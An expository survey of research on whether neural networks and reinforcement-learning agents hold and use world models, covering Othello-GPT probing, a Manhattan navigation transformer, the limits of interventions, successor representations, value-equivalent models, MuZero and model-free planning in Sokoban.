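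In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry by training probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, regardless of its colour. They used this distinction because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. A linear probe trained this way was right up to 99.6% of the time.

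To find out whether the board affected the predictions, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's top $N$ predictions, and counted the legal moves missing from the predictions plus the illegal ones among them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector to the activity in each layer.

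| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (nonlinear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner (vector) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (vector) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector edits in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The strongest evidence here comes from boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have stored suitable predictions for them, because they never came up in training. Its predictions depend on the internal board and change to match it.

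The network's move predictions may depend on more than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often predicted the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the researchers suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting moves. Perhaps it starts with shortcuts that don't need the whole board and refines the result in later layers.

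Later work also found that the network doesn't compute the board with one neat algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule is often but not always right, because it ignores whose discs were on B4 and C4. Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees to the activity of individual neurons, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Many of the neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

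They tested these descriptions by switching off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For moves outside the central squares, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of those where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so other mechanisms must contribute.

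If later layers use the board that Othello-GPT assembles from these hundreds of local heuristics, the network still has a world model, though some readers take the heuristics to show that it has none. Li and colleagues conclude more modestly that the world model explains only part of what the network does.

The experiments concern the state of the board, not its dynamics. The closest they come to dynamics is a signal for which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues cancelled this signal for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc hadn't flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. But this signal concerns a move already made, and none of the edits tests whether the network predicts the board that a possible next move would produce. The network doesn't need to predict that board to predict which moves are legal.

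Othello-GPT has no goals either, since it was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win. The nearest equivalent to serving many goals is in *MetaOthello* (2026), which studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Even when the probes for two versions were only moderately similar, researchers could use the probe for one to edit boards in the other about equally well.

### A network with a map and a destination

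*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a network that does receive goals. Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained it on random walks through Manhattan to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Almost all of its turns were legal, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes looked incoherent. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map.

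Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. They averaged the network's activity over visits to each intersection to get a pattern for that intersection, and these patterns revealed the current intersection more than 99% of the time. The bad routes came mostly from the network losing track of its location, because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When they strengthened the correct pattern throughout a test with long routes, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network was using a good map even though an outsider had recovered a bad one from it, whereas the Table doesn't use the model that an outsider can recover from it.

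To show that the network uses its position, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They subtracted the pattern for the network's actual intersection and added the pattern for the other. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without an edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

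The network also has an internal compass that tracks the direction of the destination. When the compass was disabled, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. The network therefore uses the map to determine which moves are legal, whatever the destination, and the compass to choose among them.

One experiment by Beckmann and colleagues comes close to testing whether the network models transitions. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's pattern grew the most. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, it was the intersection that the move leads to, so the network has information about which state follows from a state and an action. However, the test shows only that the network uses this information to update its position after a move, not that it predicts where several possible moves would lead before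 choosing one. It may not need to make such predictions, since a traveller with a compass and a list of legal turns can get to most places without looking ahead.

### How the tests can mislead

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn a task that the network never performed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The labels in a control task are random, so a probe that gets them right must have learned them itself. Li and colleagues suggest a related check, which replaces the trained layers with a random function. If an equally simple probe can't recover the same information from the random function's output, the trained layers probably helped make it recoverable.

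A probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. In the Manhattan network, a linear function of the intersection patterns predicts latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses these coordinates. The best directions for reading a network can also be poor for changing its behavior. Their trained probe identified the current intersection 98% of the time, but edits along its directions redirected the next move in at most 59% of cases.

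Interventions can also mislead by working through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Suppose a robot has three internal numbers, $A$, $B$ and $C$. Both $A$ and $C$ are $1$ when the door is open and $-1$ when it is closed. $B$ is always $0$. The robot drives forward if $C + 2B$ is positive, so $A$ doesn't affect its movement, and neither does $B$ while it is $0$.

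A researcher suspects that the robot stores the door's state in the direction in which $A$ and $B$ increase together. To test this, the researcher replaces the activity along that direction in a run with an open door with the activity from a run with a closed door. This changes $(A, B)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$. Now $C + 2B = -1$ and the robot stops, as it would if the researcher had found where it stores the door's state. But the robot stops only because the edit uses the difference in $A$, which carries information about the door but has no effect on the robot's behavior, to change $B$, which affects behavior but normally carries no information about the door. Changing $A$ alone would have no effect on behavior, which would expose the mistake.

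Researchers can also make the matching condition too easy to meet. Many test whether a network implements an algorithm with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activity that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables from the first run into the second, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. This requires a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

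Roughly, if different inputs always produce different activity, a complex enough map can work out what the input was, run the algorithm itself and select activity that produces the required output. Such a map could even make the Table look like the Calculator. Suppose the question is $(10, 7)$, and a researcher wants to see what changing 0.7 to 0.9 does. The map computes that the answer should now be "more than 7", and points the Table to its entry for $(5, 3)$, which also reads "more than". The Table then gives the right answer, although the map did all the calculation.

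This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which could not identify who received something in a sentence. They still found maps that perfectly matched the models to an algorithm for that task. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but researchers then have to assume that networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that clearly don't, but reports no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. The complexity of the map may also be informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on.

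Testing edits of varying strength makes accidental success less likely. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on a transformer that internally tracks the beliefs of interacting agents. When researchers inserted the beliefs from a different sequence, the transformer predicted that sequence's next step almost as well as it normally predicts the next step of its input. The researchers also mixed the two sets of beliefs in various proportions, and took the results as evidence that the transformer had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising cases.

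### The circularity objection

Richens and colleagues object that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The method requires the agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when someone changes its internal model, which they argue amounts to assuming a low failure rate under interventions. That assumption would already imply the conclusion, because Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem states that an agent that copes with enough interventions must have a causal model.

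This objection would work against someone who assumed that the agent was consistent. But consistency was an observed result in the Othello experiments, and the edits could have failed, as edits with random patterns usually did in the Manhattan network. If only agents with a world model respond consistently, a consistent response is good evidence of a world model. This inference is no more circular than inferring pregnancy from a test that is positive only for pregnant women.

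The interventions in the 2024 theorem change the environment, whereas a board edit changes the network's internal state and leaves the game as it was. If the edit works, the network's moves fit the real board less well because they suit the edited one. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network would cope with changes to the rules of Othello, and a researcher needn't assume that it would.

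The objection does apply when a researcher searches for whichever map makes the behaviour look consistent and treats every failure as a sign of having used the wrong map. Sutter and colleagues proved that this search can't fail if the researcher has enough freedom in choosing the map. The best protection is to choose the map by some other standard before making any edits. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained their probes only to report the board correctly, which didn't guarantee that edits based on the probes would change the predicted moves.

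A researcher also has to assume that untried edits would work as the successful ones did. Any experiment requires the same kind of assumption, and the results on unreachable boards support this one.

### Networks that copy a planner

Planning can be slow, so engineers sometimes train a network to copy a planner's choices. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, discusses a related approach in which training builds a world model into the agent's weights. In some of these methods, the agent learns to predict the world only as preliminary training, and the effects persist implicitly in its weights. In others, the agent writes out predicted states as it reasons and uses them to choose an action.

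A network trained to copy a planner may not consult a model. If it memorises the planner's choices, it is a lookup table. Generalising beyond the examples doesn't require a model either. On the dial with 113 positions, the network could learn to choose turns by subtraction, without predicting where any turn would lead. The planner's predictions would explain how the network got its policy, but the network wouldn't use them when it acts.

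However, a copy can also end up with a model of its own. A single artificial neuron could reproduce all 55 of the Calculator's answers by picking "more than $r$" whenever

$$0.7n - r - 0.45 > 0.$$

The neuron never computes the chance of either target, so it doesn't compare predictions as the Calculator does. But $0.7n$ is the average number of openings in $n$ pushes, which is a prediction. If an engineer changes the weight from 0.7 to 0.9, the neuron answers 54 of the 55 questions correctly for the oiled door, all except $(6, 5)$. The weight therefore comes very close to meeting all the conditions for a consulted model.

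The teacher doesn't determine which of these copies training will produce, so researchers have to test the finished network. The neuron and the memorised table give the same answers to all 55 questions, but the neuron also works for 100 pushes, correctly switching at 70. It still wouldn't help calculate the chance of exactly three openings in five pushes, because it retains only the part of the Calculator's model that its task required.

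## Successor representations, value-equivalent models and partial models

Many agents are neither fully model-free nor fully model-based, so the two terms are better understood as ends of a range. A model-free agent stores the value of each action. It can act quickly, but it has to relearn its policy when the environment's dynamics change, as *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes. A model-based agent stores the transition function and calculates those values when it has to choose. This takes longer but lets the agent adapt at once. Other agents store long-run predictions (successor representations), a model that has to be right only where mistakes would affect reward (a value-equivalent model), or a model of only part of the environment (a partial model).

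Even largely model-free agents often have a crude model available. Many keep a replay buffer, a record of past transitions that they learn from repeatedly. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) points out that this buffer can serve as a lookup table for the dynamics. For a given state and action, the closest stored transition provides a prediction of the next state.

### Getting the dynamics from action values

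In reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a number called a reward at each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the two:

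$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

An agent that stores $Q$ can simply take the action with the highest value, without using the transition function.

Suppose a robot is outside the sticky door, and a push gets it inside with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it outside. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, being inside is worth 17, and pushing earns no reward. Being outside is then worth 7, because $0.5 \times (0.7 \times 17 + 0.3 \times 7) = 7$. The robot stores the two values but no probability. Someone who knows $\gamma$ can still calculate the probability from those values. The average value after a push must be $7/0.5 = 14$, and $17p + 7(1-p) = 14$ only if $p = 0.7$.

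If a push can have three outcomes, one goal may not be enough to determine their probabilities. Suppose a push takes the robot into the left half of the hall behind the door with probability 0.5 and into the right half with probability 0.2. If the robot's goal is to reach a charger equally far from both halves, each half is worth 17. The equation then gives the sum of the two probabilities, 0.7, but not each one separately.

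Now give the robot a second goal, collecting a parcel from the left half. For this goal, let the left half be worth 30, the right half 10 and the outside 10. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities of ending up on the left, on the right and outside, there are three equations:

$$17a + 17b + 7c = 14, \qquad 30a + 10b + 10c = 20, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

The only solution to these equations is $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3$. In an environment with $n$ states, each goal adds one linear equation for every action in every state. The values for $n-1$ goals therefore determine the whole transition function, provided no equation follows from the others.

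*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves conditions on goals and rewards under which action values uniquely determine the transition function, even in environments with randomness. It also introduces P-learning, which reverses ordinary value learning by holding the values fixed and adjusting a candidate model of the environment until the two agree.

A small error in the stored values can cause a large error in the recovered model, even if it doesn't change the robot's behaviour. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and with being inside worth 100, being outside is worth about 98.6. If the robot's stored value for being outside were 1% too low, the calculation would give an opening probability of 0.41 instead of 0.7, but the robot would still push the door.

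This method uses values stored inside the agent, whereas the procedure of Richens and colleagues starts from choices alone. But choices can reveal values too. Suppose someone offers the robot a guaranteed reward in place of its chance to get inside. If the robot always takes the better option, it will refuse any reward below 7 and accept any above 7.

An agent could also extract the dynamics from its own values. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) trained agents to learn the value of every state for every goal they could reach. Agents can plan with the dynamics implicit in these values, and in the experiments this reduced how much experience they needed to learn. Once an agent has a part that extracts the dynamics and plans with them, it uses a model that was previously only implicit in its values.

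### Storing where the agent will end up

The successor representation stores predictions about which states the agent will visit, separately from how rewarding those states are. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to Peter Dayan. For a fixed policy, let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that the agent's next step takes it from one state to another. The successor matrix $M$ gives the expected number of visits to each state from each starting state. It includes the present visit and discounts later ones:

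$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}.$$

If the vector $r$ lists the reward for being in each state, then $V = Mr$. *Reward Bases* derives this by regrouping the terms in the definition of value so that $M$ contains all the information about transitions and $r$ all the information about reward.

Take three states in a chain. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to state 3, where the agent stays. With $\gamma = 0.5$,

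$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row describes an agent that starts in state 1. Its immediate visit to state 1 counts for 1, and its visit to state 2 one step later counts for 0.5. It then stays in state 3, and those visits count for a total of $0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.5$. If state 3 gives a reward of 10 at every step and the other states give none, the three states have values of 5, 10 and 20.

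Inverting $M$ gives the one-step dynamics exactly:

$$M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{I - M^{-1}}{\gamma}.$$

The agent never does this calculation. It evaluates a state by multiplying one row of $M$ by the rewards, and it stores no one-step transition probabilities. An outsider could still recover $P$ from the agent's choices if the agent accepts any list of rewards as its goal. Suppose only state 3 gives a reward, of 1 per step. If the agent prefers a guaranteed reward to starting in state 1 exactly when that reward is above 0.5, then 0.5 is the entry of $M$ for states 1 and 3. The outsider can find the other eight entries the same way and calculate $P$ from $M$.

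Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model encoded in its internal activity, and that anyone building general AI cannot avoid world modelling. But "encoded" could be meant in a weak sense here. A successor matrix determines every one-step probability, yet an engineer could build an agent around it without ever writing a one-step model.

The recovered $P$ is an average over the actions that the policy takes. Suppose the matrix implies that a robot outside a door gets in with probability 0.35 at each step. The robot may always push, at a door that opens 35% of the time. Or it may push the sticky door half the time and wait otherwise. To separate these cases, the agent needs a successor row for each action in each state, which counts visits when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy afterwards. If $e_s$ is a row with 1 for state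 $s$ and 0 elsewhere, then

$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \frac{\big(M(s,a,\cdot) - e_s\big)\,M^{-1}}{\gamma}.$$

Successor matrices for several policies would also be enough, for instance one policy that always pushes and another that always waits.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

An agent can learn a successor matrix by trial and error. Whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it shifts row $s$ of the matrix slightly towards one visit to $s$ plus $\gamma$ times row $s'$. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* calls this model-free learning, although the agent can then adapt to new rewards about as quickly as a model-based agent.

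For example, suppose the reward of 10 moves from state 3 to state 2. One multiplication gives the new values of 5, 10 and 0. An agent that stored only the old values would need to travel through the chain again to correct them.

A change in the transitions is harder for the successor agent to handle. If the reward returns to state 3 but the way there is blocked, an agent in state 2 now stays in state 2. An agent placed in state 2 for long enough learns that row 2 should be $(0, 2, 0)$, but row 1 doesn't change until the agent next sets out from state 1. Until then, it still values state 1 at 5, although starting there now earns nothing. An agent with a one-step model could work out that state 1 is worthless after correcting only the transition from state 2.

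The partial update also distorts the dynamics that an outsider would recover. If the outsider inverts the half-corrected matrix, state 1 seems to lead to state 2 half the time and directly to state 3 the other half. But state 1 never leads directly to state 3, and nothing about state 1 had changed. In a one-step model, correcting one state leaves the others unchanged.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people respond to changes as the successor agent does. In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned that one sequence ended in a larger reward than the other. Then they saw only the middle and final pictures, sometimes after a change. In some games the rewards at the two ends had been swapped. In others, each middle picture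 now led to the other sequence's final picture. Either change made the first picture of the originally less rewarding sequence the better place to start. Finally, participants rated which starting picture they preferred.

A model-based agent would adapt equally well to changed rewards and changed transitions. A purely model-free agent would adapt to neither, because it would not have gone through either sequence from the start since the change. A pure successor agent would adapt only to changed rewards. Participants' preferences shifted strongly after both changes, compared with games in which nothing had changed ($t(57) = 10.14$ for rewards and 9.05 for transitions), but they adapted more to changed rewards than to changed transitions ($t(57) = 2.89$, $p < 0.01$). Participants also took longer to answer after the transitions had changed.

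In the second experiment, 88 online participants (after exclusions) made choices instead of watching, steering a figure through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards. Their odds of correctly changing their first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in transitions.

The experimenters found good evidence against a simpler explanation, that people are just worse at learning about transitions than about rewards. They added a condition in which only the rewards changed, but the change made a different move best in one of the middle rooms. A successor matrix learned under the old policy doesn't account for the new move, because it predicts visits on the assumption that the agent will keep making the old one. People had about as much trouble in this condition as with changed transitions, and the odds of a correct change were about 1.9 times as high in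 the ordinary reward condition as in this one.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine something like a successor representation with model-based planning, since neither explains the results alone. The slower responses fit this account, because people would need model-based planning, the slower method, most when the transitions had changed. The brain could also produce the same result by replaying remembered experiences to update its stored predictions before choosing. The popular two-step decision task can't distinguish a successor agent from a model-based one, because both handle it the same way.

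### Models that only have to get values right

An agent can also plan one step at a time with a model that is partly false. When the robot outside the door plans a route to its charger, the left and right halves of the hall are worth the same, so it makes no difference which half the model predicts. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. A model that gives 0.1 and 0.6 leads to the same value for a push, because

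$$0.1 \times 17 + 0.6 \times 17 + 0.3 \times 7 = 14.$$

A simpler model could merge the two halves into a single state, "inside", with probability 0.7.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update gives the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number for the state that follows:

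$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big].$$

Here the policy selects the action $A$, and the model supplies the reward and the next state $S'$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of functions that a model has to handle. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if they produce the same update for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

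Adding policies or functions to these sets can only reduce the number of models that qualify. If a model of the push only has to give the right values for the charger, it can split the 0.7 between the halves in any way. If it must also give the right values for collecting the parcel, only the split of 0.5 and 0.2 qualifies. The same two goals made it possible to recover the probabilities from the robot's values. An outsider can recover the dynamics once the goals are varied enough to rule out every false model.

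Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly the set of models shrinks. If the rewards are known, and there are $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions in which a qualifying model can still vary is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an unrestricted transition function has 1,900 free numbers. Matching five policies and ten functions leaves at most 1,000, and matching five policies and 20 functions leaves only the true model. With a single policy, no number of functions can guarantee this, because one policy need not reveal the effects of all five actions. Functions that are weighted sums of others already in the set don't help either, since any model that matches the originals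 also matches their sums.

The practical argument for these models is that agents have limited capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that conventional model learning ignores how the agent will use its model, and so may use capacity on irrelevant details. In simple tasks, including catching a falling object and balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models had less capacity.

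A robot whose model gives 0.1 and 0.6 gets to its charger as well as any robot could, but if its goal changed to reaching the parcel, it would underestimate its chance of getting straight there. Its model is off by 0.4 for each half of the hall, so it is a poor world model in the strict sense, even though the robot consults it on every journey.

### MuZero

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, chose moves by searching through possible continuations with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the simulator.

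MuZero has three networks. The first turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, the dynamics network, takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests good actions. Before acting, MuZero runs a tree search that applies the dynamics network repeatedly to explore sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. It used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

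Training compares the rewards, values and actions predicted over five hypothetical steps with real play and the results of earlier searches. It does not require a hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

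MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, which was model-free, in 42 of 57 games. At Go, its learned model was as useful as a perfect simulator even in ten-second searches, about a hundred times as long as those used in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 simulations. MuZero also played these games well when it took the network's first suggestion without searching. By the end of training, that suggestion apparently already reflected much of the benefit of planning.

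MuZero uses its model by design, since it chooses moves by searching through the dynamics network's predictions, but how much it depends on the model varies between games. Two groups have investigated the separate question of what the model contains.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Over short horizons, the predictions for the agents' own behaviour were almost perfect. The errors grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout, although the agents had trained on sequences of those lengths. The errors were also larger for sequences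 the agent was unlikely to choose.

A model with this weakness is of limited use for discovering better behaviour. To show this, He and colleagues removed the network's suggestions, so that the search initially treated all actions as equally promising. They also removed its value estimates, so that the results depended on the dynamics network alone. Planning still worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. With the suggestions restored, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Planning then did better than the suggestions alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

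He and colleagues therefore speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it predict the effects of unfamiliar actions. Their tasks were small and deterministic, so this may not apply to Go, where long searches improved play.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states directly. They trained MuZero agents on two board games (Go on a small board and Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. Each agent had a decoder network that learned to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. In the board games, the reconstructions were accurate after a few predicted moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, they drifted from the real screens beyond about five steps, the number used in training. Small moving objects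 such as balls and ghosts were often missing or blurred.

These results are weaker evidence about the original MuZero than they might seem, because the decoder was trained together with the rest of the network. This training rewarded hidden states that were easy to decode, which the original MuZero's training did not. Adding the decoder did not consistently improve or worsen play. The average score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman and fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout.

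Guei and colleagues also looked inside a search tree for Gomoku. Some branches contained impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but MuZero's estimate still favoured Black. Across 500 games, its values remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. The model simulated positions that the rules exclude but still predicted the right winner, which is all its training required.

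Averaging over many branches helps MuZero tolerate such a model, because values that are too high partly offset values that are too low. However, when Guei and colleagues increased the size of the search, play kept improving in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations. Ms. Pacman's ghosts were among the objects the model predicted badly, and a larger search follows those predictions further ahead.

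### Models of some variables or some actions

A partial model leaves things out by design. It may predict only some of the variables that describe a state, or the effects of only some actions. For example, a robot's model could predict whether a door is open but not the temperature of the room, or what happens when the robot pushes the door but not when it pulls it.

*Deep Affordance Foresight* (2020) describes a model that predicts only some variables. It predicts affordances, which are opportunities for action, such as a handle that the robot could grasp. The model predicts which skills the robot will be able to use, rather than future camera images, which are hard to predict accurately over many steps. A robot that wants to fetch something with a tool can then plan to leave the tool within reach. These affordances don't depend on the final goal, so the robot can use the same model for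 several tasks. Some other partial models predict only reward and are hard to transfer to a new task.

*What can I do here?* (2020) restricts the model of each action to states where the action would have roughly the effect the designers intended. With five actions, there are 9,765,625 possible ten-step plans. If the model covers only two actions in each state, there are 1,024. The agent also has fewer transitions to learn. In the paper's experiments, partial models were simpler and generalised better than full ones, even when both fitted the training data about equally well. But because the designers specify the intended effects beforehand, the model may leave out an action with a useful side effect.

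*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) extends the approach to actions that last many steps, such as walking to the door, and analyses how much an agent loses by planning with a partial model. Leaving actions out can exclude the best plan, but it also lets the agent estimate the remaining transitions more accurately, and when data is limited this gain can easily outweigh the loss.

Partial models and value-equivalent models both contain less than the full transition function, but they can fail in different ways. A good partial model makes accurate predictions about pushing the door and none about pulling it. The value-equivalent model that gives 0.1 and 0.6 is wrong about pushing, but the error doesn't matter for the charger. An engineer can trust the predictions in the good partial model, but the value-equivalent model would be misleading to an engineer who didn't know which goal it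 was for.

### Recoverable but not consulted, and the reverse

The table below applies the four claims to the true one-step dynamics, except where a cell names something else:

| Agent | Recoverable | Decodable | Represented | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores action values for many goals | Yes, if the goals are varied enough | By solving equations | Expected reward, not dynamics | No |
| Stores a successor matrix | Yes, averaged over the policy's actions | By inverting the matrix | Long-run visits, not single steps | Only the long-run visits |
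| Plans for one goal with a value-equivalent model | Not in general | Only differences that affect value | Only differences that affect value | Yes, but the model may be false |
| MuZero | No guarantee | Game positions a few steps ahead, if trained with a decoder | What helps to predict reward, value and actions | Yes, more so in Go than in Atari |
| Plans with a partial model | At most the part covered | The part covered | The part covered | The part covered |

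Whether the first two agents count as decodable depends on how simple a decoder has to be. Inverting a three-by-three matrix is easy, but it isn't a linear operation, and researchers usually expect a probe to be linear. The successor matrix more clearly counts as a representation, because each entry represents the expected number of visits by the consumer criterion. The part of the agent that uses an entry multiplies it by a reward, and the result is right only if the entry matches that number.

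An outsider can recover the true one-step dynamics from the successor agent, although the agent never uses them. The robot with the false model is the opposite case. It uses a one-step model whenever it plans a route to its charger, but its choices don't reveal how often a push takes it into the left half of the hall. Inspecting its model wouldn't reveal the true probability either, because the stored value is 0.1 rather than the true 0.5.

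## Agents trained without a model

A model-free training algorithm adjusts a network's weights to make actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected. The algorithm never fits a transition function, but it also doesn't limit what the trained network computes. In a box-pushing game, for example, if predicting where a push will send a box leads to more reward, training can favour weights that produce this prediction.

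Richens and colleagues ask whether model-free training could lead to human-level AI without the difficulty of learning a world model. Their theorem shows only that a world model can be recovered from a competent agent's policy, so researchers have to experiment on trained networks to find out whether these networks contain a model and use it. Some of the most detailed experiments concern the puzzle game Sokoban.

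### A Sokoban agent that behaves like a planner

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. (Sokoban is therefore not a communicating environment, and the recovery theorem doesn't cover it.)

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next, on levels of the puzzle game Sokoban with four boxes. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its design includes no component for predicting the next state and no search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. An agent that used an explicit model to simulate 15 steps ahead solved 84%.

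Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a good definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra computation time, and their network did all three. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. To give a trained network more computation time, they replaced its first few moves with actions that had no effect. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

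These results rule out a memorised list of solutions, but not a collection of heuristics that gives better answers after more passes through the network. If planning is a property of an agent's program, researchers have to look inside the network to determine whether the agent plans.

### Plans inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design and tested whether it represents its own future moves. For each square of the grid, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. They did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so the network had already computed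 much of the information needed to predict its own behaviour. Drawn on the board, the predictions mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets.

These paths improve as the network computes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes predicted its later behavior better. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious but blocked path and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, as in a bidirectional search, where two searches meet in the middle.

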